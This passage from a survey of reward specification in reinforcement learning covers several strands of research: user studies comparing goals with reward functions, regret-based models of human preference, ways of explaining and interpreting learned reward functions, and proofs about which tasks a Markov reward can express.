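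The tasks were to move a suitcase with a robot, to stack blocks, and to drive a passenger in a car that also had to charge its battery. Each had six or seven facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions, including one that ended the task. For a goal, participants selected facts. For a reward function, they filled in a table with a score for each pair of a fact and an action. The reward for an action a in a state s was the sum of the scores for all the facts f that were true at that moment:

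R(s, a) = Σ R(f, a)

For example, participants could give 50 points for ending the task while the robot was holding the suitcase.

Fifteen participants watched videos of a behaviour and wrote goals and reward functions that should produce it. Each did this for all three tasks in both formats, which gave 45 answers per format. Rani and colleagues compared the goals with the correct lists of facts. For the reward functions, they used value iteration to compute the best behaviour and compared it with the video. They also ran two follow-ups:

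| Experiment | Participants | Correct goals | Correct reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 15, three tasks each | 18% | 47% |
| Videos also highlighted facts that became false | 5, three tasks each | 73% | 67% |
| Scores for facts alone, without actions | 15, one task each | 67% | 67% |

In the main experiment, many participants had included facts that were true for only part of the video. If the robot picks up the suitcase and later puts it down, "the robot is holding the suitcase" does not belong in the goal, although a reward function can give points for it along the way. The highlighted videos removed most of this confusion, and the two formats then gave similar results.

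Rani and colleagues conclude from the second follow-up that scoring actions had helped participants write reward functions. The evidence is weak, because the share of correct functions was higher without actions than in the main experiment, and the two experiments used different sets of tasks.

Another fifteen participants did the reverse. They saw a goal or a reward function and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with reward functions, a difference of one answer out of 45. Random guessing would have been right 33% of the time.

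However, writing reward functions took more effort than specifying goals. In the main experiment, participants took 149 seconds on average to write a reward function and 82 to specify a goal. They rated the mental demand at 12.7 for reward functions and 9.4 for goals, on a scale from 0 to 20. About 87% found goals easier to specify, even though they had made more mistakes with them.

### Do the two studies conflict?

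The two studies report consistent success rates but interpret them differently. In the main experiment by Rani and colleagues, 21 of 45 reward functions (47%) were correct, the same share that Booth and colleagues found in the hardest layouts. Booth and colleagues judged the experts against a standard of correctness and concluded that they fell short, while Rani and colleagues compared rewards with another format that also caused many errors.

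The tasks also differed in ways that matter for rewards:

| | Booth and colleagues | Rani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Role of chance | Thirst returns at random | None |
| Danger of accumulating reward | The agent can wait at the water for 200 steps | The agent cannot get stuck in a loop |
| What participants knew | The metric | One example of the desired behaviour |
| A correct reward function | Gives the best metric score in the layout | Reproduces the behaviour in the video |

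Grading each step is much safer in the tasks on the right. A participant can give points to the actions in the video, and the agent can't loop to collect them repeatedly. In Hungry Thirsty, by contrast, the agent is rewarded at every step for the state it is in, so a small positive reward can add up to more than a large one that is harder to reach.

The test by Rani and colleagues was also more lenient in one respect, because it accepted reward functions that allowed other behaviours besides the one in the video, as four of the 21 correct functions did. Under the paper's formal definition, even a function that gives zero reward everywhere counts as correct, because it makes every behaviour equally good.

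Even in these simple tasks, the discount factor could matter. Rani and colleagues note that anyone with a correct goal can turn it into a reward function by giving the same positive score for each goal fact that is true when the task ends, and zero for everything else. The scores add up, so an agent can earn something for ending a half-finished task. Suppose a goal has two facts, each worth 1, and one is already true while the other would take five steps to achieve. With discount factor γ, the agent earns 1 by ending the task now and 2γ⁵ by finishing it first, so it finishes only if γ is above about 0.87.

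Rani and colleagues also did not show that people are equally good with both formats. To do so, they would have had to decide how large a difference would matter and then rule out a difference of that size, but they tested only for differences. A rough calculation that treats all answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of −9 to +13 percentage points for the advantage of goals in the prediction task, and −34 to +34 points in the follow-up without actions. Goals could therefore be much easier or much harder to specify, and a sample of this size might not reveal it. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and warn that they may not hold in larger tasks or in tasks that involve chance.

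The two studies are compatible if people can use numbers to mark the steps they want but have trouble predicting sums over long runs. Nobody has tested this directly by giving the same people both kinds of task. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) shows that people can still make a simpler error after practice. Its non-expert participants wrote a reward function for a robot that had to move towards a cabinet, trained a policy, watched videos of it and revised the function. Two of the functions still had the wrong sign on the distance term, so they rewarded the robot for moving away.

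### What people judge when they compare behaviour

People can also convey what they want by comparing trajectories, or recordings of an agent's behavior. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose a procedure in which non-experts first turn a task's objectives into measurable outcomes, which become the terms of the reward function. The non-experts then compare trajectories, and an algorithm infers each term's weight from their answers.

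To learn a reward function from comparisons, an algorithm needs an assumption about how people make them. The most common one is that people prefer the recording with the larger sum of rewards. For a segment, meaning a short piece of a trajectory, this sum is its partial return. If two segments have partial returns of Σr₁ and Σr₂, the model gives the probability that a person prefers the first as:

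P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(Σr₁ − Σr₂))

When the sums are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as the first sum grows.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall regret. When chance plays no part, it is:

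regret = V*(start) − [Σr + V*(end)]

V*(start) is the best return available from the segment's first state, and V*(end) is the best return still available from its last. The probability of a preference has the same form as before, but the segment with less regret is now the likely favourite:

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret₂ − regret₁))

Suppose an agent in a maze gets −1 for every step and starts five steps from the exit. One segment shows two steps towards the exit and another shows two steps away from it:

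| Segment | Partial return | Best return from the start | Best return from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the exit | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from the exit | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The partial-return model predicts that people will choose between these segments at random, while the regret model predicts that 98% will prefer the one that moves towards the exit.

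When chance matters, Knox and colleagues add up the shortfall of each decision and leave luck out:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Under this version, buying a losing lottery ticket has the same regret as buying a winning one because the decision was the same, whereas the partial-return model would predict a preference for the winning ticket.

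To test the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They learned to control a delivery van on a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who misunderstood the task or were not paying attention, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

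They measured how well each model predicted these preferences with cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the answers people actually chose:

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the observed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts each loss, L, into the probability e^−L. Regret predicted the answers better, but by only about three percentage points, and neither model came close to predicting them reliably. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment that left the van in a better position relative to where it had started. So although they knew the reward for every step, they were not just adding up the rewards they saw.

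The choice of model also affected the reward functions that an algorithm learned from the answers. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to nearly optimal policies more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to nearly optimal policies, although the regret model's policies usually had slightly higher returns. The researchers had chosen some of the pairs specifically to help the partial-return model. Without those pairs, the partial-return model produced policies worse than random.

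One weakness of the partial-return model is that adding the same constant to every reward does not change the predicted preference between two equally long segments, because both partial returns change by the same amount. Yet in the maze, changing the reward for each step from −1 to +1 makes the agent avoid the exit. Under this model, no number of comparisons between equally long segments could distinguish the two reward functions. Under the regret model, such comparisons can distinguish them, because the change alters which moves are best.

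### Future consequences can enter the reward twice

Regret takes into account everything that could happen until the end of the task, so these results seem to contradict the finding that people are short-sighted about rewards. Both can be true if people already include future consequences when they judge an action or a state. P25 may have done this when ranking freedom from thirst above freedom from hunger. In the metric, water is useful only because it lets the agent eat. A reward for not being thirsty therefore credits the agent for a future meal, and the algorithm credits it again when it eats. None of these experiments tested this explanation.

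*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a similar confusion in algorithms. It arises when people compare segments by regret but the algorithm assumes they compare them by partial return. The algorithm then learns each action's advantage, which is the negative of its regret, and treats it as a reward. In a deterministic environment without discounting, the advantage of a step from s to s′ is r + V*(s′) − V*(s). This is the original reward r with potential-based shaping, where each state's potential is V*, the best return available from that state. If the algorithm learned the advantages exactly, the mistake would not change which policies are best.

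But comparisons of equally long segments can't determine a constant added to every step's value. In the maze, the advantages are the shaped rewards from the previous section, 0 for a step towards the exit and −2 for a step away. If the algorithm happened to learn values that were 1.5 higher, a step away and a step back would earn −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 in total. The agent would then repeat these two steps forever and never leave the maze.

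### Beliefs and instructions also affect the answers

The regret model assumes that people know which behaviour is best. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that people may be wrong about the environment. They give the example of a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure. This person will prefer a move to the left. If the belief is false, an algorithm that uses the regret model and is given the real grid will infer that the person wants the robot to be on the left.

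Marklund and Van Roy suggest scoring a segment by its partial return plus V(end), the person's estimate of the future return from its last state. The algorithm learns this estimate separately from the reward, so it can attribute the preference for moving left to a mistaken belief. In their simulations, the method recovered the right reward function even when the simulated people had false beliefs. The method predicts the same preferences as regret if the person's estimates are correct, the environment is deterministic and both segments start in the same state, because V*(start) then cancels out. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise that only requires people to understand how the environment would unfold under the policy they are watching.

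The way people compare segments can also be changed. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) reused the delivery task and showed some participants each segment's partial return or regret. Participants' preferences followed the number they saw more closely, although nobody had told them to use it. Teaching people to calculate partial return or regret had a similar effect, with ten participants in each group. Changing only the wording of the question helped for some preference models and settings but not others.

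Closer agreement with a model did not always lead to a better reward function. The algorithm learned nearly optimal behaviour more often from the answers of participants trained in regret than from those of a control group. Training participants in partial return gave comparatively poor results.

The researchers also taught people in the delivery task and then tested them in a new one, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. Those who had learned to use partial return kept using it, but those who had learned to use regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning both regret and a new task was too tiring, and the regret group did report more difficulty staying focused.

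## Do explanations make a reward function easier to understand?

Participants in the Hungry Thirsty study could see all four reward values, yet more than half of them wrote a function that failed in the hardest layouts. Knowing the values is evidently not enough to predict how an agent will behave, so researchers have looked for ways to explain reward functions. Some explanations help. The simplest, a list of everything the function rewards and by how much, has done well in tests on people. But the list gets harder to use as it grows, and someone who knows it by heart may still predict the wrong behaviour.

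### Four tests of understanding

To compare explanations, researchers first need a measure of understanding. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose four measures for reward functions of this common form:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s) + …

Each φ (phi) is a feature, a measurable property of the state such as a car's speed. Each w is the weight on the corresponding feature.

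| Test | What the person does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | Describes which features matter and which matter more | Overlap with the correct features and rankings |
| Feature sub-selection | Picks the relevant features from a list and gives them weights | Overlap with the correct features and rankings |
| Preference elicitation | Picks the best of several trajectories | Share of correct answers |
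| Best demonstration | Performs the task as the reward function would favour | 1 minus the normalised regret |

The overlap is the number of items that appear in both the person's answer and the correct one, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the correct order of importance is A, B, C, and a person names all three features but puts C above B. The correct answer has six items: the three features and the comparisons A > B, A > C and B > C. The person's answer has five of these and one wrong item, C > B, so the overlap is 5/7, or about 0.71.

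For the demonstration, Sanneman and Shah compare the return of the person's trajectory with that of the best one:

BD = 1 − [G(best) − G(person)] / G(best)

This formula fails when returns are negative. In a maze with a reward of −1 per step and an exit five steps away, someone who takes seven steps scores 1 − 2/(−5) = 1.4, which is better than the perfect score of 1. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, use a version that divides by the gap between the best and worst possible trajectories:

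BD = 1 − [G(best) − G(person)] / [G(best) − G(worst)]

If the worst trajectory wanders for 25 steps, the same person now scores 1 − 2/20 = 0.9.

These tests measure two kinds of knowledge. In her doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) ran an experiment with four such measures and used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups measures that tend to rise and fall together. She found two groups, one reflecting how well a person's features and weights match the agent's, and the other how well the behaviour matches.

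A person could get a reward function's ranking of states entirely right and still not know what the agent will do. In Hungry Thirsty, for example, P25's reward function and another with the same ranking can lead to opposite behaviour.

### Describing the reward or showing the behaviour

The most direct explanation lists every feature and its weight. Sanneman and Shah see three problems with it. A person may not be able to keep many features in mind, the features of a learned reward may mean nothing to people, and even someone who understands them all may be unable to turn them into a plan. A shorter list of the most important features eases the first problem but may leave out one that matters in some situation. Another remedy is abstraction, which merges features into broader concepts. For a car, the distances to pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles might become a single feature called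 "safety distance".

Other explanations show what the agent does and leave people to infer the reward. An agent might demonstrate the best and worst trajectories under its reward function. *Policy summaries* instead show short clips from the states where the choice of action matters most. One method defines these as the states with the largest gap in expected return between the best and worst actions. *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (2024) treats explaining by demonstration as a teaching problem, on the view that people reason from behaviour to reward much as inverse reinforcement learning algorithms do when they infer a reward function from an agent's actions.

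The choice of examples matters because most behaviour is compatible with many weights. If a delivery van takes two extra moves, each with a penalty of 1, to avoid a sheep, a viewer learns only that the penalty for hitting a sheep is more than 2, so it could be 3 or 50. A second clip, in which the van hits a sheep rather than make a detour of 60 moves, would show that the penalty is between 2 and 60.

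A third approach combines the two. Sanneman and Shah describe reward decomposition, a method that Juozapaitis and colleagues published in 2019. The designer splits the reward into named components, and the agent learns a separate estimate of future reward for each one. The estimates for an action add up to its expected return, and a bar chart can show what each component contributes.

The reward function that P23 wrote for Hungry Thirsty can serve as an illustration. It is very nearly the sum of −0.05 on every step, 0.55 when the agent is not thirsty and 0.55 when it is not hungry. With food nine steps from the water, the averages from the earlier calculation split up like this:

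| Average reward per step | For not being thirsty | For not being hungry | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying at the water | 0.50 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Commuting to the food | 0.32 | 0.12 | −0.05 | 0.39 |

The table makes it easy to see the fault, which is that staying at the water earns more reward only because of freedom from thirst, which the metric does not count. The bars also show the reward summed over time, a step many of the experts had neglected.

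*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars on 124 non-experts, who studied an agent playing a simple strategy game. One group saw reward bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Saliency maps highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's decisions. The researchers scored how well each person understood the agent, partly by asking them to predict its actions. Only the group that saw both explanations had a statistically significant improvement over the control group. The bars may still help on their own, since a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected with about 31 people per group.

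### What people learned from explanations

In their 2021 paper, Sanneman and Shah predicted that describing features would work better in simple settings and showing behaviour would work better in complex ones. They then tested a broad range of explanations on people in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). As the number of features grew, people understood the reward less well and reported a higher mental workload. But direct information about the reward remained effective even with many features, contrary to their prediction. Abstractions helped people understand the reward better than any other approach except direct information, and with many features they also lowered the workload.

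This matters most for people who are doing other tasks at the same time. Experiments in Sanneman's thesis varied how many tasks people did at once and how many agents were involved. Her results suggest a trade-off between giving people complete information and keeping their workload down. Abstractions looked like a promising compromise if they suited the setting and the user.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah examined the trade-off more closely. In their first experiment, each square of a 5 × 5 grid had a reward between −1 and 1, and participants had to find the path with the highest total. Participants saw only a heat map that merged the squares into between one and eight groups. The researchers measured each map's complexity and distortion. Complexity is the amount of information, in bits, that the groups carry about the squares. Distortion is the mean squared error of the best guess at each square's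 reward from its group.

For example, four squares might have rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1. Grouping the first two together and the last two together gives best guesses of 0.9 and −0.9, so every guess is off by 0.1 and the distortion is 0.01. Pairing 1 with −1 and 0.8 with −0.8 makes both guesses 0 and raises the distortion to 0.82. Both maps have a complexity of one bit because each has two equal groups. The researchers also made some maps deliberately unhelpful, for instance by grouping squares into vertical strips, so they could vary distortion separately from complexity.

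The second experiment replaced squares with colours. The reward depended on how much blue a colour contained, and participants collected coloured samples along a path. In each experiment, one reward function varied smoothly and the other did not. Participants ranked features by importance, drew their best path and answered a standard workload questionnaire. Fifty-one people took part in the first experiment and 47 in the second, and the researchers excluded six and two of them for failed attention checks or incomplete answers. The table gives the correlations, which can range from −1 to 1:

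| Reward function | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and path score | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, smooth | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, in jumps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

When the researchers pooled the data for each experiment's two reward functions and accounted for differences between people, workload did rise significantly with complexity in both experiments.

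The ranking task itself partly explains the very strong correlations between distortion and ranking scores. A person who reads a heat map correctly can rank the squares only as well as the map allows, so a distorted map guarantees a poor score. The path scores are more informative because participants also had to plan. In the grid task, distortion always had a weaker link with planning than with ranking, and in the colour task it had no clear link with planning. Sanneman and colleagues give two possible reasons. The first is that some participants found the best path by luck even when the map was uninformative. The second is that the grid's heat map lay on the squares where people planned their path, while the colour map was separate, so people had to look up each colour before planning.

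More recent studies have moved towards tests with an objectively right answer. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) proposes training several agents in one environment with different reward functions, then asking people to work out each agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. The correct answer is the goal the researchers used in training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* offers practitioners a score for how well a reward function matches a person's preferences, which they can use without interpreting the function themselves.

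Two studies test whether an explanation helps people correct a robot's reward function. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people guided a robot arm by hand to teach it what it had not understood. In one condition the robot first performed the task according to its current reward function, and in another it named a feature it was uncertain about. Workload tended to be lower when people watched the robot's attempt, but the task was so easy that the study could hardly have detected a difference. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people compare a robot's behaviours with and without an explanation to guide them, and the robot updates its estimate of the reward after each answer. The researchers can therefore judge an explanation by the robot's final reward function as well as by what people say about the explanation.

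### Saliency maps on learned rewards

All these explanations are easier to produce when the designer has written the reward function and can name its features. A learned reward may instead be a neural network that takes in an image and outputs a number. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) believed they were the first to try applying interpretability methods for neural networks to such rewards. They used saliency maps, which here show how much the reward would change if each pixel changed slightly.

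The first test used a small grid in which an agent got a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square and 0 otherwise. The goal appeared at random in one of two corners. A network received images of the grid from before and after each move and learned to predict the reward. The agent covers the goal when it arrives, so the network would need the earlier image to locate the goal and apply the true rule. But the saliency maps showed that the network relied almost entirely on the later image.

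Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal is visible anywhere and 1 if not. They tested this on images they made by hand. When they removed the goal, the network gave a reward close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they showed two goals and let the agent reach one, it gave a reward close to 0.

The wrong rule did little harm in a new version of the grid with goals in both corners. The network's outputs changed completely, to about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative rewards for other steps. Yet a policy trained on these rewards did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, presumably because reaching a goal still gave the highest reward. The rule would fail badly in a world with an object that made all the goals disappear, since the agent would head for that object.

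The same thing happened with Seaquest, an Atari game. The saliency maps showed that the network mostly watched the score display, which changes at the moment the agent earns a reward. When Michaud and colleagues erased the display, the network's outputs became much noisier. They then trained policies with and without the display and measured the true return:

| Seaquest | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward |
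|---|---|---|
| Score displayed | 1,746 | 712 |
| Score erased | 934 | 540 |

Erasing the displayed score lowered the return by 24% with the learned reward, but by 47% with the true reward, which did not depend on the display. The 24% drop is therefore poor evidence that the learned reward had stopped working.

Saliency maps often highlight irrelevant changes because they give every change in the output equal weight. Multiplying all rewards by ten changes the output a lot but doesn't change the best policy. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change the output only slightly but send the agent somewhere else. Michaud and colleagues concluded that reward functions may need their own interpretability methods.

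### Simplifying a reward before looking at it

Jenner and Gleave (*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, 2022) took up this suggestion. Potential-based shaping can make a reward function look complicated without changing the best policy, so they search for the shaping that makes it look as simple as possible. A small network supplies a potential for each state, and training adjusts the network to lower a score meant to reflect how hard the reward function is to read. One such score is low when most rewards are close to zero, and another is low when the reward changes little from one step to the next. People then look at a plot of the simplified function.

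They tried this on a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 at a single goal square. When they disguised this reward function with shaping, even with random potentials, the method recovered something close to the original. It also worked for a denser reward that favoured a particular path.

A low cost does not always make a function readable, however. On Klassen's bicycle road, where each move earns −1 and the move into the goal earns 100, the second cost, which favours steady rewards, gives −1 for every move, including the last. This makes it obvious that only the number of moves matters. Under the logarithmic version of the first cost, several simplified functions tie for the lowest cost. One gives 0 for a forward move and −2 for a backward move. Another swaps these values, which seems to punish progress, although riding straight to the goal is still best. This example supports Jenner and Gleave's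 recommendation to show users the results of several costs.

The method did less well on learned rewards. Jenner and Gleave trained reward models on simulated preferences and on demonstrations in the grid, and the learned rewards remained hard to read after simplification. In a task where a car must climb a hill, simplified rewards were clearer but still noisy. Because the method had worked so well at removing disguises from noise-free rewards, they think the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the learned reward. If so, the method would be useful for finding faults as well as for reading rewards. But they judged readability themselves, by looking at the plots, and did not test whether simplification helped other people predict behaviour.

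### Named features inside reward models

Newer work on language models tries to recover the list of features and weights that a learned reward lacks. Its main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers name a feature by looking at the text that activates it most. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one of these networks into a reward model so people can trace each score back to a small number of features. *SAFER* (2025) uses one to look for safety-related features in an existing reward model, by comparing responses that people chose with ones they rejected. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues) measures how strongly a reward model has learned to reward features its designers wanted and features they did not.

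Naming features improves on saliency maps, which show which parts of an input affect a network's output but leave people to guess what the network detects there. The names can be unreliable, though. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) ranked features by how differently they responded to two classes of examples and found only modest differences, spread over many features. One feature responded clearly to symbolic mathematics. Another responded to words such as "think", "remember" and "must", but also to common function words, so its meaning was uncertain. The paper does not claim that either feature causes the model's reasoning. To find out whether a feature affects the reward, researchers would have to change it and measure the score, much as Michaud and colleagues did with their handmade images. They would still have to train a policy to learn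 whether the change in score alters what an agent does.

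## Can every performance metric be written as a reward?

In most of the work so far, researchers assume that a suitable reward function exists and study how well people can write or read it. Richard Sutton stated this assumption, called the reward hypothesis, in 2004. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) quotes it as the idea that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar (single-number) reward.

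Even if a reward function exists for every performance metric, a designer may be unable to find it. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) points out that someone could correctly describe a squirrel as maximising a single reward for survival and still not know how to write a reward function that makes a machine act like one.

If a designer already knows the best policy, and that policy always takes the same action in a given state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other makes that policy optimal. But this designer has no need to train an agent. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) accept in *Reward is enough* that, in principle, a designer can encode any behaviour with a reward chosen to induce it.

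Whether a reward matching the metric exists also depends on what the reward may take into account. Bowling and colleagues note that, given a numerical score for whole histories, one can reward each step with the change in the score. The question is harder for Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step, like the reward functions in the earlier sections.

### A task that no reward on single steps can express

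Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, begin by asking what a task is. Naming the best policy is not enough for them, because it leaves open whether an agent that walks into a fire is worse than one that never leaves the start. They consider three richer notions:

| A task is | Example |
|---|---|
| A set of acceptable policies | Always move in the same direction, whichever it is |
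| An ordering of policies | Going to the goal is better than staying put, which is better than entering the fire |
| An ordering of trajectories | Reach the goal safely in under 30 steps, or just a subgoal in under 20 |

For each notion, they prove that some tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them. A courier with two trips to make can illustrate their main example. On each trip it takes either the bridge or the tunnel, and the designer wants it to use each route once, in either order. The state records only which trip the courier is on. Let b₁ and t₁ be the rewards for taking the bridge and the tunnel on the first trip, and b₂ and t₂ those on the second:

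| Plan | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, then tunnel | b₁ + γt₂ | Yes |
| Tunnel, then bridge | t₁ + γb₂ | Yes |
| Bridge twice | b₁ + γb₂ | No |
| Tunnel twice | t₁ + γt₂ | No |

The returns of the two acceptable plans add up to b₁ + t₁ + γ(b₂ + t₂), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable plans. So no choice of the four rewards can give both acceptable plans higher returns than both unacceptable ones. If the designer gives the acceptable plans equal returns, at least one unacceptable plan has a return that is as high or higher.

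Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. It relies on a policy's expected return being a sum of the rewards, each weighted by how often the policy visits a state, with later visits discounted. The algorithm looks for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same return and place every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action below them by the largest possible margin. If that margin is zero, no Markov reward works.

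The algorithm needs a full description of the environment. This matters because a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. This problem does not arise in Hungry Thirsty, because its undiscounted sparse reward matches the metric in every layout.

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed by any reward function, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Designers do not choose their goals at random, so these shares are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice.

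Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest in a shorter version of the paper that when the algorithm fails, the state may lack information that the task requires. The courier's state, for example, doesn't include which route the courier took on the first trip. If it did, the designer could give a reward of 1 for taking the other route on the second trip.

### What a goal must be like

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference ranking of histories, and of lotteries that produce different histories with given probabilities. They prove that a Markov reward can represent such a ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, and the fifth is new.

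| Condition | What it requires | A goal that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A judgement on every pair of outcomes, even if only that they are equally good | One that involves justice and mercy, for a designer who cannot compare them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring the bridge to the tunnel, the tunnel to the ferry and the ferry to the bridge |
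| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, leaves their order unchanged | Deliver as many parcels as possible, with a limit on average complaints |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B | Avoid crashes first, and consider time only to break ties |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | Use each route once |

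The first four conditions guarantee a score, u, whose expected value ranks all the lotteries. The fifth allows this score to break down into steps. For a step t followed by a history h:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The discount factor γ(t) can differ from step to step, so a goal may meet all five conditions and still not fit the usual formula, which has one fixed discount factor.

A limit on an average violates independence. Suppose the courier may cause at most one complaint a day on average. Plan A delivers 5 parcels with 1 complaint, and plan B delivers 9 with 2, so only A is allowed. Suppose the courier instead follows plan C, which delivers 5 parcels with no complaints, on half of all days. Mixed with C, plan A averages 5 parcels and 0.5 complaints, while plan B averages 7 parcels and 1 complaint. Both mixtures are allowed, and the one with B is better because it delivers more parcels.

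The goal of avoiding crashes first and arriving on time second violates continuity. Continuity requires some crash probability at which a lottery between crashing and arriving on time is exactly as good as arriving late for certain. No such probability exists, because the lottery is worse than arriving late if there is any chance of a crash and better if there is none. With a finite list of policies, a large enough crash penalty would still rank them correctly, but the size needed depends on the environment.

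Skalse and Abate prove in *The Reward Hypothesis is False* that no scalar Markov reward can express certain multi-objective tasks, risk-averse tasks and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. They largely agree with Bowling and colleagues on the mathematics. But Bowling and colleagues treat the conditions as requirements for a rational goal, whereas Skalse and Abate count goals that violate them as counterexamples to the reward hypothesis.

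### A ratio, worked through

Many ordinary metrics are not sums over steps. Examples in *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Weng and Tan, 2023) include the Sharpe ratio in finance, which divides an investment's average gain by its risk, and cost per action in online advertising.

Suppose an agent buys one advertisement in the morning and one in the evening, and the metric is the day's total cost divided by its total sales, so lower is better:

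| Cost per sale | Small evening ad (€1, 1 sale) | Large evening ad (€20, 10 sales) |
|---|---|---|
| **Morning newsletter (€10, 10 sales)** | €1.00 | €1.50 |
| **Morning billboard (€40, 10 sales)** | €3.73 | €3.00 |

The small ad is better after the newsletter, and the large ad is better after the billboard. If each ad had a fixed reward, the difference in reward between the two evening ads would be the same whatever the agent had bought in the morning, so no such reward can rank all four plans correctly.

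A fixed reward can still give the best plan the highest return. If each purchase earns c × sales − cost, and c is the lowest cost per sale that any plan achieves, the best plan has a return of 0 and every other plan has a negative return. Here c is €1, and the four returns are 0, −10, −30 and −40. But the designer would have to solve the problem first to know c. If the designer guessed €5, the newsletter and small ad would have a return of 44 and the newsletter and large ad a return of 70, so the agent would choose the large ad and spend €1.50 per sale instead of €1.

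A reward for a percentile also depends on a hidden number. To get the lowest possible 95th percentile of delivery time, a designer could reward every delivery that takes less than T minutes, but this works only if T is the lowest 95th percentile that any policy can reach.

### What memory can recover, and its price

If the state also records the day's cost and sales so far, the designer no longer has to guess c. The reward for each purchase can be the amount by which it lowers the cost per sale, which is negative if the cost per sale rises. The large evening ad then gets a reward of −0.50 after the newsletter and +1.00 after the billboard. If the reward for the first purchase is minus its whole cost per sale, the day's rewards add up to minus the day's cost per sale. A score for the worst moment of an episode can be written as a reward in the same way if the state records the lowest value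 so far.

The drawback is a larger state. If the metric covered a month of 30 such days, with up to €60 and 20 sales a day, the agent might have to distinguish up to 1.1 million combinations of cost and sales. Remembering the full history would require far more states. Hungry Thirsty has six actions, so an agent can choose about 60 million different sequences of actions in the first ten steps alone. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on full histories are a reasonable target for learning.

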